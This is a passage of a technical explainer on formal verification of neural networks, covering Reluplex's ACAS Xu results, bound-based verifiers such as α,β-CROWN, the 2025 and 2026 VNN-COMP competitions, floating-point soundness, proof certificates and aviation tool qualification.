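| 4 | The same if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away, but more slowly than one's own aircraft | 42 | all proved | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 19,355 | 58,914 |
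| 6 | If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | | |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | proved | 99,634 | 227,002 |
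| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (on a different network from property 6) | 1 | proved | 19,944 | 88,520 |

The 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 reported violations and five timeouts. The 166 checks that finished took about 877,000 seconds in total, or ten days. The 41 proofs of property 1 took nearly half of that time, averaging 2.7 hours each.

Reluplex made about three million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations for a single network. It never nested more than 69 splits, out of a possible 300, and reached that depth on property 8. For property 3, the depth averaged 22. Nesting 22 splits could produce over four million cases, but the proofs of property 3 took only about 1,240 splits per network because most branches ended early.

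Some of the regions are smaller than the table's short descriptions suggest. Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and within about 2.4 degrees of a head-on course. Both aircraft must be flying at least 960 feet per second, so they would cover the distance between them in less than a second. Property 7, in contrast, covers every distance, direction and speed that its network accepts, and Reluplex could not finish checking it.

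Katz and colleagues left three of the 45 networks out of their tests of properties 3 and 4. These three apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds until they lose vertical separation. *NNV* (2020), which introduces a later verification tool, reports that Reluplex proved property 3 for 42 networks and found violations in three. Those three must be the ones Katz and colleagues omitted. The violations aren't necessarily faults, since "clear of conflict" can be reasonable advice when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another minute.

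### What the violations and timeouts meant

Property 2 covers cases where the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. "Clear of conflict" seems the obvious advice in these cases, so it should not rank last among the five advisories. Reluplex reported an input that made it rank last on 35 of the 36 networks.

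Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and all 36 networks are used when the previous advisory was a turn. A network may therefore advise another turn even when the intruder is far away. This bias explains why "clear of conflict" doesn't rank first, but it doesn't fully explain why it ranks last, below even turns in the opposite direction.

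The figure of 35 is also slightly too high. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) reports that two of these networks satisfy the property and that rounding had produced false counterexamples for them.

The violation of property 8 was a real fault. The property concerns an intruder behind one's own aircraft and on nearly the same heading, with 100 seconds left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. It requires the network to continue a weak left turn or advise "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The network's advice for that input differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues write that retraining will address it.

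In both cases the solver found an input that broke a rule. It took people who knew the system to decide that the rule was wrong in one case and the network in the other.

Reluplex reached no answer on the five checks that timed out. A later tool finished checking property 1 on all 45 networks in about four hours and property 7 in under three hours, according to *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. The ten properties later became a competition benchmark, and solvers had 116 seconds for each check in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. The benchmark was still in use in the 2026 competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) summarise in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

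### Robustness at five points

Katz and colleagues also tested one of the networks for local robustness at five arbitrary points. The table gives the result and the time in seconds for five values of δ, the largest change allowed in any input value.

| Point | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved, 57 | proved, 609 | violated, 24 | violated, 239 | violated, 135 |
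| 2 | proved, 5 | proved, 57 | proved, 285 | proved, 1,167 | proved, 5,880 |
| 3 | proved, 1 | proved, 53 | proved, 99 | proved, 436 | proved, 863 |
| 4 | proved, 7 | proved, 656 | violated, 1,168 | violated, 977 | violated, 2 |
| 5 | proved, 6 | proved, 221 | proved, 1,331 | proved, 4,344 | proved, 14,560 |

At points 2, 3 and 5, the advisory stays the same for every δ in the table. At points 1 and 4, it first changes at a δ between 0.025 and 0.05. Further queries could narrow that range to any width by repeatedly testing its midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change. Five points on one network are too few to say how robust the networks are in general.

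The proofs take much longer as δ grows. At point 5, increasing δ from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the time from 6 seconds to about four hours. In a small region, most ReLUs stay active or inactive throughout, so few are left to split on. Finding a violation never took more than 20 minutes, less than the hardest proofs, because the search can stop at the first counterexample, while a proof has to rule out every branch.

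## How large a network can be verified in 2026?

There is no single size limit. Ladner and colleagues report that the leading tool in the 2026 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million weights and biases. The same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties for two networks with fewer than 80,000 weights and biases each. Reluplex, an earlier tool, had needed hours for some properties of a network with 13,000. The faster tools that followed it compute much tighter bounds, so they settle many questions with few splits or none.

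### Bounds that keep track of the input

The network that computes |x| takes an input x between −0.4 and 0.4, and its output y = r₁ + r₂ must stay below 0.5. Bounding each ReLU by a fixed number proved only that y ≤ 0.8. A linear relaxation bounds each ReLU more tightly, with a formula in x.

If the sum s entering a ReLU ranges from l to u, with 0 in between, the graph of max(0, s) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

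max(0, s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

With l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, this gives r₁ ≤ (x + 0.4)/2. The second ReLU receives −x, so r₂ ≤ (0.4 − x)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels:

y ≤ (x + 0.4)/2 + (0.4 − x)/2 = 0.4.

So y cannot reach 0.5, which proves the property without a split. Unlike the fixed bounds, the linear bounds preserve the fact that r₁ is large only when r₂ is small, because they bound both in terms of the same x.

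The lower bound on a ReLU is max(0, s) ≥ αs, which holds for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the verifier can choose a different α for each ReLU. With α = 1 for the first ReLU and α = 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −0.4. With the same α for both, x cancels again and the bound is y ≥ 0, the true minimum.

In a deeper network, the verifier starts with a formula for the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its linear bounds until the formula contains only the inputs. Each step is a matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly, and the verifier doesn't need to solve a linear program.

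### When the bounds are too loose

A relaxation can fail to prove a property that is true. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that severe over-approximation can cause silly mistakes, although the approach works well in practice.

Take a network that computes z = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.2) on the same range of x. Its output rises to 0.2 at x = 0.2 and falls back to 0 at x = 0.4, so it always stays below 0.25. The best linear bounds give only z ≤ 0.3. To do better, the verifier splits on the first ReLU:

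- If it is inactive, the first term is 0, so z is at most 0.
- If it is active, the first term is exactly x. Choosing α = ½ for the other ReLU gives z ≤ x − (x − 0.2) = 0.2.

Both results are below 0.25, which proves the property. This method, called branch and bound, computes bounds and stops if they show whether the property holds. Otherwise, it splits the problem and computes new bounds for each branch. In the worst case it still has to try every combination of ReLU states, as Reluplex does, but it can usually stop early on most branches.

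Good bounds greatly reduce the need for splitting, but they don't remove it. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, doesn't split at all. It looks for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds, and stops if neither settles the question. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 46 per cent, although about two thirds of those were counterexamples. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for the winner. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

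The winner was α,β-CROWN, which also came first in 2023 and 2025. The α is the slope described above, which the tool adjusts step by step to tighten the final bound. The β is used to handle splits. In a deep network, a split fixes the sign of some internal sum, for example s ≥ 0, which does not give a simple constraint on the inputs. The tool therefore adds β·s to its upper bound on the output, with β ≥ 0. The bound remains valid because s is not negative in that branch, and a well-chosen β makes it tighter.

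For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to an optimiser such as Gurobi as a mixed-integer program. It first computes tight limits on every sum. The 2017 comparison between Reluplex and Gurobi did not have these limits.

### Which verifiers are SMT solvers?

Marabou, the direct successor to Reluplex, was first released in 2019 and has since been updated to version 2.0. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, it combines an optimisation procedure with bounds on every layer, and can split a query into parts that run in parallel. It also handles many kinds of layer besides ReLUs. Marabou finished second in the 2023 competition but did not take part in 2025 or 2026.

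An SMT solver in the strict sense pairs a SAT engine with a theory solver, and the two exchange information throughout the search. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, a French tool that finished third in both 2025 and 2026, use branch and bound instead. Marabou is a borderline case because it grew out of an SMT solver and solves the same problems, but does its own splitting without a separate SAT engine.

NeuralSAT and PICID are SMT solvers in the strict sense. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) connects an established SAT solver, CaDiCaL, to Marabou, which serves as the theory solver. CaDiCaL has one true-or-false variable for each ReLU, which records whether it is active. Marabou checks whether the ReLU states chosen so far are compatible with the linear constraints.

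The main benefit is learning from conflicts. Suppose the solver has fixed eight ReLUs and reaches a contradiction that depends only on the second being active and the fifth being inactive. It then adds the constraint "the second is inactive or the fifth is active" and never tries that combination again. Reluplex could jump back over irrelevant splits, but it did not save such constraints.

If linear constraints have no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. PICID uses the weights in this sum to find the splits responsible. Constraints with zero weight are not needed for the contradiction, so the solver can leave the corresponding splits out of the new constraint. The weights can also form part of a checkable proof.

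Isac and colleagues compared the tools on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with 90 minutes for each:

| Tool | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Marabou (proof-producing version) | 127 |
| PICID | 137 |
| PICID on 16 processor cores | 155 |
| NeuralSAT | 180 |

The general-purpose SMT solver cvc5 solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours in preliminary tests. NeuralSAT learns from conflicts too, but it also uses linear bounds like those described above. PICID omits these bounds because they are hard to turn into detailed proofs, and its developers say this is why it doesn't scale as well as the leading tools. Tight bounds seem to help more than learning from conflicts, though both are useful.

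Tools in the competition that are not SMT solvers still solve SMT problems. Every query is written as a search for a counterexample, and the first version of the competition's input language was a subset of the standard language for SMT solvers.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks (sets of related queries) in the main track. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most benchmarks had a total time limit of six hours or less.

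| Tool | Queries solved in 2026 (of 3,373) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% |

Vibecheck was new. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

The overall shares slightly overstate performance, because nearly a third of the queries concern very small text classifiers. Results vary widely between benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved every query in 13 of the 24 benchmarks and did worst on the small transformers in the table below. "Parameters" are weights and biases, and "inputs" are the numbers that can vary.

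| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (slightly larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
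| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries, mostly in a few seconds, not counting start-up time. PyRAT proved property 1 on each of the 45 networks in less than three seconds. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 networks it finished, though on much older hardware. The slowest proof of property 2 took α,β-CROWN 13 seconds, Vibecheck 18 and PyRAT 25. Property 7, on which Reluplex ran out of time, is false, and all three newer tools found a counterexample in under two seconds.

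These figures don't predict how a tool will do on a new network. The participants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking, and many adjust their tools to them. The people who propose a benchmark also decide how hard it is. For CIFAR-100, they removed the queries that a basic bound calculation could prove.

### Why the number of neurons is a poor guide

Levy and Perl write in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) that exact verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. The VGG-16 result contradicts this as a general rule, since the standard version of that network has about 13.5 million ReLUs. Levy and Perl base their claim on the problem's NP-completeness and on the 2017 Reluplex paper. But NP-completeness describes the worst case and doesn't imply a limit at any particular size, and Reluplex is no longer a good measure of what solvers can do.

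Levy and Perl's claim better fits the harder problem of measuring what fraction of a region violates a property. An ordinary verifier only has to determine whether any violation exists. To estimate the fraction, Levy and Perl recommend RoMA, a statistical method that uses random samples. In a test on small networks, including ACAS Xu, its estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes. The exact algorithm took hours, and on slightly larger networks it had not finished after 24 hours. They also object that a solver needs a network's weights, whatever the network's size, and the owners of commercial models often keep them secret.

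In many cases, the number of inputs matters more for verification than the number of neurons. With few inputs, a verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, each with tighter bounds. Doing the same for an image network with 3,072 inputs would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. This helps to explain why tools can handle image generators that have tens of millions of parameters but only five inputs.

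Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of inputs. In one benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The benchmark's designers put an image generator in front of the network, so the inputs are the aircraft's position and heading error plus two numbers that vary the scene. Nine tools solved all 60 queries. But the proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

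The size of the region matters because it determines how many ReLUs can switch. If x lies between 0.1 and 0.4, the solver has no cases to consider in the |x| network, since the first ReLU is always active and the second always inactive. The VGG-16 queries allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. When only one pixel can change, most of the network's ReLUs are likely to stay in the same state. Another benchmark tests whether a classifier's answer can change when a camera moves by distances as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 queries, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. The ACAS Xu rules cover much larger regions, and property 7 covers every input its network accepts.

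Two networks can compute the same function, yet one can be harder to verify. For example, x equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x), so a designer could replace x with two ReLUs that switch at zero. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that more of their ReLUs can switch but the outputs stay the same. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of the benchmark's queries, while SuperSimple, which cannot split a query into cases, solved 52.

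Training can make a network easier to verify. In certified training, the developer computes bounds during training and penalises the network when they allow a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way, which α,β-CROWN then checked on 10,000 images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For a network trained and tested for changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range in each pixel value, the tool reached no answer on 14.3 per cent of images. For a network of the same type trained and tested for changes of up to 8/255, it reached no answer on only 1.3 per cent, even though the regions to be checked were four times as wide in every direction. But training for larger changes reduced accuracy. The second network classified 58 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85 per cent for the first.

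The difficulty also depends on whether the property is true. If it is false, a tool can often find a counterexample by following the network's gradient, which shows how to change the input to push the output in a given direction. This takes much less computation than a proof. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers in which most weights can only be +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN solved 36 of its 45 queries, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property of these networks.

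This makes some aviation networks much better candidates than others. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, contributed three networks that predict how long a component will last, with up to 262,000 parameters and 800 inputs. Seven tools solved all 62 queries about them. Some queries allow changes of up to 40 per cent, but only in 2 to 16 inputs. A guarantee over every image a runway camera might record would be far harder to prove.

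### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size because their attention mechanism multiplies computed values by each other and applies exponentials. A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but splitting the range of these curved functions only tightens their linear bounds without making them exact, so the verifier may have to split the same range many times.

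The vision transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60 per cent of small photographs correctly. Their designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The queries allow each pixel value to change by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

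Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but this result needs caution. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all queries with known counterexamples, so the benchmark may not expose a tool that reports proofs of false properties. ACT also finished tenth overall and solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries.

Transformers with few inputs are easier to verify. Some of the image generators in one of the competition's benchmarks contain transformer components, and α,β-CROWN solved all but one of the queries in that benchmark.

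The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, tests solvers on a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier sorts these lists into two classes. One version detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. For each test sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around their lists of numbers. The solver checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

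The leading tools solved all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample here is a point in the box, which may not correspond to any sentence. A proof may not cover a new paraphrase, because the paraphrase may fall outside the box. The formula doesn't include the language model, so the proofs don't cover what a chatbot will write. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on bounds for large GPT-type language models in a 2026 project called ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues cite.

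## Can the solver's own answer be trusted?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT answer can't be checked this way, and it can be wrong even if the solver's algorithm is sound, because the program may have a bug or make a rounding error. Some solvers therefore produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Even a correct proof may not apply to the aircraft if the network on board differs slightly from the one in the formula.

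### How rounding gets in

The soundness proof for Reluplex assumes exact arithmetic, but computers usually use floating point, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

General-purpose SMT solvers typically avoid rounding errors by using exact fractions. Katz and colleagues chose floating point instead because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots. Each pivot reuses numbers that earlier pivots rounded, so errors can build up.

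Their program checked for this after every 5,000 pivots. It put the current values of the right-hand variables into the original equations and added up the differences between the results and its stored values. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, the program rebuilt its current equations from the original ones, using far fewer pivots than the search had taken. Most experiments needed at most two repairs. Katz and colleagues write that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. The repair also uses floating point, and an error smaller than the threshold could still change the answer in a close case.

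Rounding caused the two false counterexamples to property 2. It could also cause a false proof, which is harder to notice.

### The verified network and the deployed one

A verifier usually reasons about a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed images that exploit the rounding errors, showing that this difference can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They could also make CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, return wrong results by changing the network's structure or weights.

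More careful arithmetic inside the verifier does not guarantee that its answer holds for the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that methods such as interval analysis can correctly bound a network's exact output without correctly bounding the output that the deployed network will compute. They also built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and behave differently as a result. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

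These networks were designed to mislead, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. The risk of an accidental failure depends on how narrowly the property holds. The |x| network's output stays below 0.4 when the limit is 0.5, so a rounding error would have to reach 0.1 to break the property. But many ACAS Xu properties only compare two scores, and a solver can prove that "clear of conflict" never has the best score even if it comes within a billionth of the best somewhere in the region. A developer can require a larger margin, but then has to show that rounding errors never exceed it on the actual hardware.

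Deployment can change more than the rounding. Developers often compress a network by storing its weights with fewer digits, which produces a different network that needs a new proof. Compilers may also reorder the sums. Jia and Rinard suggest modelling the floating-point details of both the verifier and the deployed program, or using quantised networks, which avoid floating point. DO-333 addresses a similar problem in conventional software. To get credit for the compiled program, a developer who proves a property of the source code must show that compilation preserved it.

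### Wrong answers in the competitions

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a mistaken claim of proof still earns points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

Kaulen and colleagues counted the errors in the main track of the 2025 competition in two ways, because some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another. In the stricter count, a counterexample is valid only if it violates the property on the organisers' machine. In the other, it is also valid if it falls short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. The errors in both counts include SAT answers without a valid counterexample.

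| Tool | Correct answers (strict count) | Errors (strict count) | Errors (with tolerance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox samples points and returns UNSAT if it finds no violation, a method its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". For every tool, the additional errors in the last column are UNSAT results that a near-miss counterexample contradicts. Some of these results may be right, since an output can come within a millionth of the limit without crossing it.

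One benchmark tests whether verifiers answer correctly on problems with known answers. Its designer turned 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does.

Errors can also come from software that a verifier relies on. A footnote in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* describes such an error affecting Marabou, which passed some vision transformer queries to the optimiser Gurobi. Gurobi could report that a query had no solution when counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team helped find the problem.

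### A proof that a small program can check

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to produce a certificate with each UNSAT answer. The certificate is a tree that records the search. Its root is the original question, and each fork splits on one ReLU. At each leaf, where a branch ends, the linear constraints alone are contradictory.

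The certificate shows the contradiction by giving a multiplier for each equation. Every equation has 0 on its right-hand side, so the multiplied equations must also add up to 0. If the bounds on the variables force the sum to be negative, the constraints have no solution. A theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist, and the simplex method can produce them as it runs.

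Take the question whether the |x| network's output y can reach 0.5 when x lies between −0.4 and 0.4. In the branch where the first ReLU is active, s₁ is at least 0 and r₁ equals s₁. The certificate first needs a lemma, an intermediate result about the second ReLU, and then the contradiction itself:

| Equation | Multiplier for the lemma | Multiplier for the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ − x = 0 | 1 | −1 |
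| s₂ + x = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y − r₁ − r₂ = 0 | 0 | −1 |
| r₁ − s₁ = 0 (in this branch) | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum** | s₁ + s₂ = 0 | x + r₂ − y = 0 |

Since s₁ is at least 0, the lemma's sum shows that s₂ is at most 0. A ReLU whose input is at most 0 returns 0, so r₂ is at most 0. For the contradiction, x is at most 0.4, r₂ is at most 0 and y is at least 0.5. So

x + r₂ − y ≤ 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1.

The left-hand side would have to be both 0 and negative, so this branch contains no counterexample. In the other branch, r₁ is 0 and r₂ is at most 0.4, so the left-hand side of r₁ + r₂ − y = 0 is again at most 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the equation cannot hold.

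The checker confirms that the root matches the original question and that each fork covers both states of a ReLU. It also checks that each lemma follows from a permitted rule and that the multipliers at each leaf give a negative sum. It never has to search, pivot or divide, so it can be far simpler than the solver.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 ACAS Xu queries with the answer UNSAT. The certificates had 1.46 million leaves in total, and the check failed on 77 of them. The team passed those 77 to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver with exact arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds on each to confirm that the UNSAT answer was right even though the multipliers were wrong. A solver that is too slow for a whole ACAS Xu network can still settle the few small pieces where rounding makes the check fail.

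### What the proofs cost

Producing the certificates added 5.7 per cent to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the query. But the true increase may be higher, because the team switched off some of Marabou's bound calculations for this test, as they could not yet produce proofs for them.

PICID does not use the linear bounds that make other verifiers fast, so it can produce detailed proofs. NeuralSAT uses these bounds but produces less detailed proofs. Isac and colleagues compared the two on ACAS Xu in 2026. Each tool solved a different set of queries, so their average times do not cover the same queries.

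| Tool | UNSAT answers | Average time to solve | Average time to check | Proofs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICID | 95 | 631 s | 503 s | 94 |
| PICID on 16 processor cores | 110 | 618 s | 1,014 s | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 76 s | 2,816 s | 58 |

NeuralSAT gave no proof for 55 of its UNSAT answers, and its checker ran out of time or memory on another 22. The checker also has to make repeated calls to an optimiser that uses floating point.

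PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so an independent program called Carcara can check them with exact arithmetic. Where PICID detects that its multipliers are wrong, it marks a hole in the proof. On a benchmark of control systems, PICID answered UNSAT to one query for which Marabou had found a counterexample, but the proof had holes marking where the error could lie. Carcara rejected two other PICID proofs on that benchmark.

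Proofs can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that proofs on ACAS Xu contained about 302,000 sets of multipliers on average. Most belonged to lemmas that the solver had recorded but never needed. The paper's method works backwards from each leaf to find the lemmas that the leaf depends on, and deletes the rest. This step alone made the proofs 80 per cent shorter.

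A second step removes lemmas that a contradiction does not need. In the |x| example, the lemma lowers the upper bound on r₂ from 0.4 to 0. Without it, the sum could be as high as 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the lemma is needed. If the question were whether y can reach 0.9, the sum would be at most −0.1 even without the lemma, so it could be removed. The method tries removing the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops when removing another would eliminate the contradiction.

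Together, the two steps reduced the average ACAS Xu proof to about 53,000 sets of multipliers and cut the checking time from 66 seconds to 8, but they made solving 11 per cent slower. A proof of that size is useless as an explanation for a pilot.

Shorter proofs also save memory. With a limit of 16 GB, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and solved 123. The version with only the first step never ran out of memory. It solved 151 queries and reached the five-hour time limit on the other 29. Adding the second step reduced the number solved to 148.

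### Who checks the checker?

The original checker for Marabou's proofs was an ordinary C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could contain the same kinds of error as the solver. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their version, Imarabou, uses exact arithmetic. They proved that its test for contradictions is sound, that each split covers every case, and that the rules for lemmas are valid. They did not prove that the whole program is correct, and left that to future work.

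This reliability made checking much slower. On 90 queries about a small robot's navigation network, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and Imarabou about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the difference comes from data structures chosen to make Imarabou easy to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

Carcara has no formal proof of correctness, but other programs can translate Alethe proofs for Isabelle/HOL, an established proof assistant. Another approach is to prove that the verifier itself is correct. Isac and colleagues cite a verifier from 2026 with such a proof, Rocq-NN-Roll, but it can handle only a few neurons.

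No certificate covers every step from network to answer. Marabou and PICID simplify the network before they start recording a proof, and an error at that stage would go undetected. If the simplification alone settles a query, there is no proof, as happened with 46 of PICID's 246 UNSAT answers on the safeNLP text benchmark.

### Qualifying a verifier for aviation

The aviation software standard DO-178C requires a developer to qualify any tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output. RTCA's DO-330, published in 2011, sets out how to qualify a tool at five levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

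The strictest tool qualification levels (TQLs) apply to tools that could put an error into the airborne software, such as code generators. A neural network verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it would normally need TQL-5, the least strict level. If the developer used its proofs to justify skipping other required work on Level A or B software, it would need TQL-4. DO-333 also requires the developer to justify that a formal method is sound, which is hard for a solver that rounds its numbers.

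Certificates could make qualification much easier. If a checker verifies every UNSAT answer, the developer no longer relies on the solver's output alone and could argue that only the checker needs qualification. The checker is smaller than the solver and would not have to change each time the solver's search improves. The developer would still have to show that the formula matches the deployed network.

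It is unclear whether anyone has qualified a neural network verifier under DO-330. None of the seven teams ranked in the 2025 competition mentions such qualification when describing its tool. A company may have done so without announcing it, because qualification applies to a tool's use in a particular project and developers need not publish it.

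## Does a proved property make the aircraft safe?

A proved property does not make the aircraft safe by itself, because it describes only one decision, and a collision results from many decisions and from how both aircraft move between them. People also have to write the properties, and a network can satisfy all of them but still fail in a situation that nobody described. Reluplex proved most of the properties it checked on the original ACAS Xu networks, but Bak and Tran later found encounters in which the same networks steer one aircraft into the path of another.

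### Following the aircraft over time

A network and the aircraft it steers form a closed loop. The network's advice changes where the aircraft goes, and the new position determines the next advice.

Take a drone that the wind pushes half a metre towards a wall every second. Once a second, a network with a single ReLU reads the distance x to the wall, in metres, and moves the drone away by max(0, 1 − x). The next distance is

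x′ = x + max(0, 1 − x) − 0.5.

A solver can easily prove that the network commands the drone to move away whenever it is less than a metre from the wall, but this doesn't guarantee that the drone will avoid the wall. If wind pushed the drone towards the wall at 1.5 metres a second, the network would still have this property, and a drone that started 1 to 2 metres away would crash within two seconds.

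Closed-loop analysis starts with a set of states, here every distance x from 1 to 2 metres. It bounds the network's output on that set, uses the equations of motion to compute the next set of states, and checks whether that new set overlaps the collision set, here x ≤ 0. It then repeats these steps from the new set.

In the first second the network's output is 0, so the drone ends up 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the wall. Over this new range of distances, the output lies between 0 and 0.5. If the analysis combines the smallest distance with the smallest output, it gets 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0, which would put the drone at the wall. This is a false alarm, because the output at 0.5 metres is 0.5, not 0.

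Smaller cells remove the false alarm. Suppose the analysis divides the distances into cells 0.25 metres wide. Between 0.5 and 0.75 metres, the output is at least 0.25, so the drone stays at least 0.25 metres away. Between 0.25 and 0.5 metres, the output is at least 0.5, which also keeps the drone at least 0.25 metres away, as do the outputs in the cells further out. The drone therefore never gets closer than 0.25 metres, however long it flies.

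Aircraft are harder to analyse because turning involves sines and cosines. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory also determines which network runs next. If a cell allows two different advisories, the analysis has to follow both.

### Proofs under narrow assumptions

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) presents VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. It uses this kind of analysis to verify that both are safe. According to Bak and Tran, the HorizontalCAS analysis used 227 hours of processor time and 74 million cells, although it covered only one speed for each aircraft.

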